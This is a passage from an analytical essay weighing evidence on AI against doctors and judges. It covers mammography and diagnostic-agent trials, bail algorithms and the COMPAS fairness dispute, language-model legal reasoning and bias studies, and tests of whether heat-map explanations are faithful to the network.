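Many people seem to want something similar from systems that act for them. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI or state no preference. The first AI could not explain how it reached its outputs. The other two could explain this accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like a thoughtful person. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail and the allocation of medical resources. The survey didn't offer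 a human decision-maker as an option, so it doesn't show that people would accept a machine's decision on bail. It also fixed accuracy as equal, so it doesn't measure how many extra mistakes people would tolerate to get familiar reasoning.

An explanation can also make it fair to blame someone who had the power to act on it. Matthias's responsibility gap is widest for systems whose contents nobody can read. He notes that people can inspect and correct the written rules of older expert systems. The same is true of an interpretable model. If a hospital has seen a graph showing that its model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death, and uses the model to send patients home anyway, it can't claim that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable.

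An explanation can't make the network answerable for its decision. Suppose a woman's family receive a complete and accurate explanation, which is that her age counted against her, and they think this was a bad reason. The network has no licence to lose and can't make amends. The family need to take their complaint to someone who can change the rule and has a duty to hear them.

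## How machines compare with doctors

The case for automation used invented error rates. Researchers have made many real comparisons in medicine, but the strongest compare doctors with and without a machine's help, rather than a machine with a doctor. The studies also differ in how they measure success. A system can beat doctors on simulated cases, or help them find more tumours, without anyone knowing whether patients live longer as a result.

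### Breast screening with AI support

The best evidence comes from breast screening. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reader improves detection but roughly doubles the work (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support and later excluded 19, according to HealthDay (2026). In the AI group, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but a commercial system first scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet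 study shows*. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the trial's results. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, a relative increase of about 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women showed no sign of a large increase in false alarms, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

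AI support could still have led radiologists to miss cancers that they would otherwise have caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not worse than ordinary reading by more than a set margin, and it did. AusDoc's headline presents the result as a 12% cut, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 against 48), which usually means larger than two centimetres, but Sánchez treats these counts as descriptive only.

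Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. That looks like a clear win, but it depends on how researchers calculate sensitivity. If screening finds $s$ cancers per 1,000 women and $i$ more appear before the next round, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{s}{s + i}.$$

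This gives a sensitivity of $6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)$, or about 80%, with AI support, and $5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76)$, or about 74%, without it. Most of the gain comes from the larger $s$, since sensitivity would still have reached 78% if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76.

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and in those cases the woman is treated unnecessarily. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and these cases count as successes in the formula.

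In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) think the additional cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, though some small invasive tumours also grow too slowly to cause harm. None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

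### The German study

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the scans. For each scan, the radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The system tagged a scan as normal if it rated cancer very unlikely. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the system rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologists read every scan and could reject the alerts.

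Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did. About the same share of women were recalled for more tests in both groups. These figures are adjusted, and the raw detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The system rated 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal and 53% in the comparison group, so the radiologists seem to have used the AI viewer more often for easy scans. Correcting for this makes the AI group's results look better.

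The researchers tested the correction with a comparison where AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of 0.8%, though with a wide margin of error. This result is reassuring, but the test can't replace random assignment. The researchers' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the system.

The German results give more reason to worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI's do. Screening with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never spread. Screening found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

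Eisemann and colleagues list ScreenTrustCAD among other prospective studies in which screening that included AI found more cancers. But when Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the three randomised or paired prospective trials that met their criteria, including MASAI, the average increase in cancers detected was 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. MASAI is a strong trial, but it tested one way of using AI in one country, so it would be premature to expect a 29% increase elsewhere.

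### Screening without a radiologist

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the system had cleared every scan it tagged as normal without a radiologist reading it. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But the screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group on scans the system had tagged as normal.

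Such a system would make autonomous decisions about more than half of all women, and on these numbers it would do better than two radiologists without AI. But this result was calculated without running such a programme, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as they did in the study.

It may also understate how many cancers the system would miss. Radiologists without AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the system rated as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 among 154,891 such scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but one possible reason for the lower rate is that radiologists looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal".

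AI performs less well in studies where it reads every scan alone. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled nine such studies and found a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. Ordinary double reading in MASAI had almost the same sensitivity but a much higher specificity. Among 1,000 women without cancer, MASAI's radiologists would recall 15, while the AI would flag 76. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different women and systems. A programme could also set a stricter threshold so that the AI flagged fewer women without cancer, but it would then miss more cancers.

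Performance also varied widely from study to study. AI alone averaged 0.89 on the measure on which the pneumonia network scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ciurescu and colleagues would expect a new study to find anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so a programme that bought a system based on the average could get a mediocre one. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, Italian guidelines similarly suggest using AI to decide whether one or two people read a mammogram.

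The evidence for autonomous screening is better for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Google's system struggled to detect in real clinics. Sánchez describes a trial in which another deep learning system examined 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance for the US regulator. This doesn't establish that the system outperforms eye specialists, but it may be enough for a patient who would otherwise go without an examination.

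### Open-ended diagnosis

A doctor reading a mammogram answers one question about one kind of image, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI support for this kind of reasoning. On written cases, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors who could not scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

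Somebody had already examined the patients in the written cases and chosen which facts to include, so the trial has the same limitation as the studies that followed Meehl's work on formulas and experts. Its result is therefore weaker support for taking the doctor out of the decision than it first seems.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, MIRA, that has to gather the information itself. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system. It starts with the patient's main symptom and asks questions by text chat. It can then order blood tests and scans, read the results, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. The cases came from the records of real patients at a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. A second language model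 played the patient and answered from the history in the record.

Four board-certified doctors at a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years of experience, split 311 of the cases about evenly and used the same simulated patient and tools as MIRA. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these cases correctly and the doctors 78.1%. A separate group of four trainees and two specialists diagnosed 71.1% of the same cases correctly. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, wrongly attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six.) MIRA's treatment also followed medical guidelines more often than the doctors'.

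MIRA was less impressive at deciding whether to admit patients to hospital. In a separate test of 80 constructed cases, it admitted every patient who needed admission, but it also admitted 6 of the 20 patients with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home. When beds are scarce, unnecessary admissions could harm other patients who need them.

### Objections to the MIRA study

The *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper shows how easily a comparison can favour the machine. In the first version, MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing prescriptions and the doctors matched only 5.1%. A referee pointed out that MIRA had instructions to list every drug, while doctors could write "continue home meds", which was scored as no match. Nearly all of the gap came from how the doctors had filled in the form, and the analysis was revised.

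The referees also objected to the original comparison group, which had four trainees. The researchers responded by recruiting the four board-certified doctors, and MIRA still outperformed them, by about 10 percentage points instead of 17. None of the four was a specialist in emergency medicine, because Germany has no such specialty. It is therefore unknown how well MIRA would do against American emergency physicians, who treat such patients every day.

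Another objection was that the simulated patient was too coherent. The language model playing the patient answered from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is clear and which leaves out much of the confusion. Its answers are therefore likely to be clearer than those of a frightened person in pain. The MIRA paper reports a check that the model never gave away the diagnosis, and argues that any remaining coherence helped MIRA and the doctors equally. But experienced doctors may be better than MIRA at getting a clear history from a confusing patient, in which case the simulation removed one of their advantages.

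MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the board-certified doctors, requesting 51% of those in the original records compared with their 28%. One referee wrote that a system that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is "just expensive". The authors replied that the additional tests were cheap and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors. It also requested fewer blood tests than the Boston hospital had. But the simulation made ordering unusually laborious, because the doctors had to tick individual items from a list of 246, whereas in a real hospital they could order a standard panel in one step. This may have led them to order fewer tests than they normally would, which may explain some of MIRA's advantage.

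The choice of cases is another problem. Every patient had a single main diagnosis from the list of eight, and the researchers dropped cases whose records lacked essential information. Emergency doctors also see patients with several illnesses, or with symptoms that are never clearly explained. Some of the records could also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since they are available to researchers who register and OpenAI does not disclose what it trained the model on. The researchers think this is unlikely but accept that their results may be an upper bound.

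The referees were eventually satisfied, although one still considered the reliance on old records from a single hospital a limitation. That verdict seems fair, because MIRA beat two groups of doctors at a task that resembles emergency medicine and the result held up through several rounds of criticism, but how much of its lead would remain with real patients is unknown. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4o was already out of date when the paper appeared, so a newer model might well do better.

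### Google's AMIE

The same issue of *Nature* carried a study of Google's AMIE, a system for managing a patient's care over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged 95% of its first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans. They also found its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of cases, compared with 62% for the doctors.

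Actors are more realistic than a language model reading from a summary, but this comparison also gave the machine an advantage. Doctors seldom run a whole consultation by typing. The doctors worked in Canada and India, but the researchers based the cases on British guidelines, which the doctors could look up. A system that writes out every dose and follow-up date will also score well for precision, while a busy doctor may know the dose but not type it. On the harder questions in a separate test about medicines, AMIE was right only 57.9% of the time and the doctors 47.8%, even though both could look up drug information. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

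### From test scores to patients' outcomes

In these studies, the claim that a machine working alone makes better diagnoses than doctors rests on written cases and simulated patients. The trials with real patients support a different claim, that doctors find more disease with a machine's help. This was also the case in a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious spots, and in 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, which are less likely to be dangerous, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

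MASAI comes closest to measuring harm to patients because it tracked interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to catch. The interval cancer rate with AI support was no worse than with ordinary reading, but the trial did not establish that it was better. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain. For a programme that is short of radiologists, an equally safe result with 44% less reading is a good reason to use AI, whether or not it prevents any deaths.

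Detecting an effect on deaths would take a far larger trial. If 3 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer within ten years of ordinary screening, and AI support would prevent a tenth of those deaths, researchers would need about 500,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI. Health services will probably have to decide about AI in screening without this evidence, and rely on interval cancers and the stage at which doctors find tumours.

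Emergency diagnosis should be easier to study because many bad outcomes follow within days or weeks. A randomised trial of a system like MIRA could count missed diagnoses, return visits and deaths. The referee who worried about the simulated patient thought research was already moving towards real clinics, and mentioned the work of OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health. Their assistant gives doctors suggestions in live primary care but makes no decisions.

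Good results in development are a poor substitute for such a trial. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in clinical use scored only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Doctors were receiving the model's warnings about real patients before anyone outside had checked how often those warnings were right.

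## How machines compare with judges

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a mammogram. Courts rarely get such a clear answer, but bail decisions come close. An American judge's decision about whether to release someone before trial depends largely on a prediction, and if the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out whether the prediction was right.

### Bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with those of an algorithm trained on records of past cases. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, a form of machine learning but not deep learning. In a simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing a larger share of defendants, or cut the share jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

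These are projections, and they are difficult to make mainly because researchers only know what released defendants did. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, nobody can observe what he would have done. The researchers could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the record, such as a threat to a witness in the courtroom. If judges often notice such things, the people they jail are more dangerous than their records suggest, and this assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is.

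Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this because courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 90 commit a crime. Strict judges release 80, of whom 11 commit a crime. The algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail as well. If only 8 of the remaining 80 committed a crime, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

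This method can test whether the algorithm picks out the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released, but not whether it would be safe to release the people whom even lenient judges jailed. The projected 41.9% fall in jailing requires releasing many people whom judges jailed, so it depends more heavily on assumptions about what those people would have done if released.

A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating races equally. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer the objection for those two aims, but a judge might have others that nobody recorded.

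In a later study of New York City judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't establish that most judges make such mistakes, and a court might do better to help the ones who do than to replace all its judges.

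### The COMPAS dispute

American courts already use risk scores, and the best known come from COMPAS, a commercial tool dating from the late 1990s. COMPAS does not use deep learning, but outsiders can't follow its calculation because the company keeps it secret. *Psychological AI* reports that courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, that it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and that it is not publicly known whether its formula is a simple weighted sum or something more complicated.

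The same paper claims that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. An experiment by Dressel and Farid had found that laypeople were as accurate as statistical algorithms at predicting who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges usually get no such feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how accurately people predict reoffending.

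The dispute over COMPAS is mainly about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from a Florida county. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk much more often than white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants.

Both can be true. Let $p$ be the share of a group who reoffend, $t$ the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk, and $v$ the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

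$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

Suppose $t$ and $v$ are both 60% in each of two groups, so the tool satisfies Northpointe's measure. If half of the first group reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 40% of its non-reoffenders. If a quarter of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags only about 13% of theirs. The developers could equalise these two error rates only by letting $t$ or $v$ differ between the groups. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool or judge can equalise all three quantities. Unequal policing may also skew the recorded reoffending rates.

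ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants the same chance of being released as anyone else, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing in every case. Publishing the formula would not settle which measure should take priority.

### Applying the law

Bail decisions depend mostly on a prediction, but judges also decide what the law requires. Researchers have tested language models on this second task by giving them cases from earlier experiments with real judges.

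In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) asked American federal judges to spend 55 minutes on a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision fitted an earlier ruling and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. How the defendant is portrayed is legally irrelevant, and law professors in a survey expected the earlier ruling to have more influence.

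*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared the decisions of the language model GPT-4o with those of 31 judges on the same case. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, which were strongly affected by the precedent. Law students had responded in the same way as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked.

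GPT-4o was not clearly the better judge, even though it ignored the factor it should have ignored. It followed the precedent closely, but Spamann and Kloehn describe that precedent as weak, and a good judge might reasonably give a weak precedent little weight.

The same two researchers then tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a case that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. The case concerned a fictitious car accident, and the main question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

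Klerman and Spamann had told some judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming's fairly rigid rule for these cases is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which judges apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. An outcome counted as correct only if it followed what the rule or standard seemed to require, and any departure counted as an error. Posner and Saran acknowledge that such a departure isn't always lawless, because a standard gives judges some discretion, which they may have been using.

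The judges weren't necessarily guessing, even though 52% is close to chance. Klerman and Spamann report in their 2021 draft that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If about half the versions of the case called for the cap, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be marked correct about half the time. That judge would be ignoring the law in the versions that called for the cap, but for a reason many people would find decent.

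The judges also had only 50 minutes and worked without the law clerks who normally help them with technical questions. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a fairly clear legal doctrine more reliably than a hurried judge. It has little bearing on cases where lawyers disagree about what the doctrine is.

Posner doesn't think his results support replacing judges. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that models learn the official account of the law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges in practice. Someone who thinks judges should be less subject to those influences could see this as a reason to use models.

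### When the law and fairness conflict

A lease might let a landlord evict any tenant who pays late. If a tenant paid one day late because she was in hospital, many people would look for a way to avoid evicting her, but they would be less forgiving if she had been late ten times.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested how models handle conflicts between legal rules and fairness. Across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, it compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced rules and fairness, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more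 rigid than people.

Requiring reasons affected people's responses but had little effect on the models'. This matters for the argument that courts must give reasons. Judges have to write opinions partly because a judge may change her mind if she can't find a good argument for her first reaction. If a model reaches the same outcome whether or not it has to justify it, its written reasons may not provide this check. The result also fits a more charitable reading, that the models had already decided by applying the rule and their reasons simply stated it.

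Giving the models precedents also had little effect, which is surprising because GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in the war-crimes case. The rule in these experiments may have been clear enough to settle the models' answers without a precedent.

Models can take account of a rule's purpose in other settings. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked humans and models how far they agreed that people in various scenarios had broken a rule. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer who brings a badly behaved monkey does the reverse.

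In the first of five experiments, Llama 3.2 90b, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o all gave weight to both wording and purpose, as the 115 human participants did. The models did the same with new stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so they weren't simply repeating published results.

The two papers are compatible, because a rule's purpose is part of what the rule means, while fairness to the tenant may be a reason not to apply the rule. Katz and Zamir also told the models which of the two to follow, so a model might look rigid because it obeyed that instruction too literally. Nunes and colleagues compared the models with laypeople, so their results don't establish that the models interpret rules as judges do.

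### Writing a judgment

Choosing between two outcomes is only part of a judge's work. In Poland, the National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an exam. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyse a case in writing. Those who pass also have an interview.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave an exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B-v2.6. They also built a system that could look up statutes and past rulings for the models. The models scored well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but all three failed the written judgment. They invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly.

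The researchers had practised on five past exams, and the results had looked satisfactory. They had also used language models to mark the written work, but these marks often differed from the official examiners'. Using one model to grade another's legal reasoning could therefore make that reasoning look much better than it is. Karp and colleagues describe a similar result in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam but did badly at drafting a legal petition.

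All three models in the Polish exam date from 2025, and newer ones might pass, so the failure is better evidence about these models than about what machines can ever do. But it does show that a high score on legal knowledge is a poor guide to whether a system can write a sound judgment.

A judge also has to hear arguments from opposing lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that judges must be open to persuasion to give a fair hearing, but if they always side with the better speaker, the lawyers' skill decides the case.

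The researchers took 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed with one another, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Others, including both openly available and proprietary models, then decided the cases. The researchers measured how much the decisions depended on the quality of the advocate. For example, if one side won 70% of the time with a strong advocate and 40% with a weak one, the stronger advocate would have raised that side's win rate by 30 percentage points on the same facts and law.

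Researchers found that how easily a model seems to be persuaded depends on the setting, because hearing two opposing advocates makes different demands from hearing one. A test in which a single user tries to persuade a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave in court.

The right figure is hard to know. Zero would mean the arguments made no difference, and a very high figure would mean richer parties could buy outcomes. Good lawyers also sway human judges, so a court considering a model would want to know how much judges are swayed on the same cases. The test starts from short summaries in which the facts are already settled, whereas real advocates spend much of their time arguing about the facts.

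### How consistent models are

Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary far less than people's. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the typical spread of GPT-4o's and Claude 3 Opus's answers was about half that of people's, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match human variation. These results support the claim that machines would reduce the noise in judges' decisions.

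But the choice of model can matter more than the choice of judge. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which researchers asked five systems for advice on whether to break a contract for a better offer when the person breaking it could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Each model was very consistent, but the two almost always disagreed. The models were giving advice, not rulings, but a court that bought one for its consistency might unknowingly adopt one company's view of a contested question.

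Consistency also depends on keeping the question fixed. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein re-examined cases in which lawyers and judges had used language models to interpret legal texts. In one, a federal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelman and colleagues found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, often enough to alter who would win. A lawyer who discovered which wording produced the answer they wanted would have an advantage unrelated to the law.

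The largest test of consistency comes from China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced 177,100 versions of the facts in 1,100 court documents by changing one detail at a time. They changed details of the defendant or victim, such as sex and ethnicity, and details of the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They removed cases in which Chinese law might make the detail relevant, so none of the changes should have affected the sentence. They had 16 models from several countries pass sentence.

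The study found inconsistency and bias across the models. Bias was stronger for demographic details than for others. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. With so many cases, a test can detect biases too small to matter much to any one defendant, so their size is more important than their number. Human judges can't take the same test, so the results can't show whether judges are fairer than the models.

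These results seem at odds with the other experiments, in which the models applied rules rigidly and sympathy did not affect their decisions. Part of the explanation may be that a car-accident case has two possible outcomes and a doctrine that points to one of them, whereas a criminal sentence can be any number of months within a wide range. An irrelevant detail is more likely to influence the result when the law allows that much discretion.

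Hu and colleagues also report that models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges tended to be more biased. They measured accuracy by agreement with past judges, so a model could score well by copying their bias.

### When nobody can check the answer

The Chinese test shares a problem with nearly all research on machine judges, because courts often have no independent outcome against which to check a decision. In breast screening, by contrast, researchers can count the cancers that appear later, however the radiologist or the software classified the scan.

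Some legal questions have a right answer that the court may never learn. A defendant either committed the burglary or did not, and a jailed defendant either would or would not have reoffended if released. Other questions have an answer that lawyers can check, such as whether an appeal arrived before the deadline. But when everyone agrees on what the burglar did and what the statute provides, and disagrees about whether he deserves two years or three, no further fact will show who was right. For this reason, Suttle and Lillis chose cases with a dissenting judge, where competent experts had already failed to agree.

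Researchers have to use substitutes for measuring whether a decision is right, such as testing whether a model can predict what a court will do. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on its merits in one term of the US Supreme Court. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Simple accuracy could do this, because if the court overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed, a program that always predicted "overturned" would be right 70% of the time without reading anything. Even perfect predictions would not show that the court was right.

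Another substitute is expert opinion. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes an experiment at Stanford in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers above their colleagues'. This is a fair way to compare tutors, but experts may prefer an answer because it is clear and well organised rather than because it is correct.

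Nobody can calculate human judges' error rate on hard cases either, so there is no more evidence that judges get these cases right than that machines do. A hospital could tell the woman with pneumonia that fewer patients died when the network allocated beds, but a court has no outcome that shows whether a sentence was right. It therefore could not justify a burglar's sentence by telling him that its model is right 95% of the time. It would have to give him reasons that he and an appeal court could examine.

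A language model can produce such reasons in seconds. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that judicial opinions are legitimate partly because readers take a persuasive opinion as a sign that somebody worked carefully from the law to the conclusion. Models can now write persuasive opinions without that work, so a persuasive opinion is weaker evidence of it than it used to be. Posner similarly doubts that the reasons a model gives are what drove its decision.

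An appeal court can still review a model's stated reasons, as it reviews a human judge's. Experiments like Posner and Saran's also allow a check that would be impractical with a judge. If a model's opinion gives a precedent as the reason for its decision, researchers can remove the precedent from the file and run the case again. If the outcome stays the same, the precedent probably wasn't the reason.

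## Whether explanations of deep networks are true to the network

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the network, so its faithfulness needs to be tested, for example by removing a precedent and running the case again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, or how closely it resembles human reasoning. A doctor can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but testing faithfulness usually takes an experiment on the network.

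The right experiment for testing whether an explanation is true to the network depends on the kind of explanation. The main kinds are heat maps over an image, Shapley values, counterfactuals, and a language model's own stated reasoning.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a coloured layer over an image that marks the parts that most influence the network's output. *Explainable AI*, a 2023 article on radiology, describes heat maps as by far the most common kind of explanation in that field. Ras and colleagues divide the methods for making them into two families. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Perturbation methods cover or alter part of the image, run the network again and compare the two outputs.

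The two families can give different results for the same case, as a one-unit version of the hospital's network shows. Its score was $0.6 - 0.2h$, where $h = \max(0,\; a + l - 3)$, $a$ is the patient's age above 50 in decades and $l$ is lactate above normal. The woman with pneumonia had $a = 2$ and $l = 2$, so a gradient method gives −0.2 for both age and lactate: another decade of age or unit of lactate would lower her score by 0.2. For the man of 50 with the same lactate, the method gives zero for both because a slight change in either would not affect his score, but two more units of lactate would lower it to 0.4 and he would lose the bed.

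A perturbation method resets the woman's lactate to normal, which raises her score from 0.4 to 0.6. Resetting her age to 50 instead has the same effect. Each fact seems to account for the whole loss of 0.2, so adding the two effects gives twice the real loss. One method measures the effect of a small change and the other measures the effect of removing something, so neither is wrong, but a doctor who sees only a coloured picture can't tell which effect it shows.

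### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and made the map again. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if the map still outlines the bird, it doesn't explain how the trained network recognised it.

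Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

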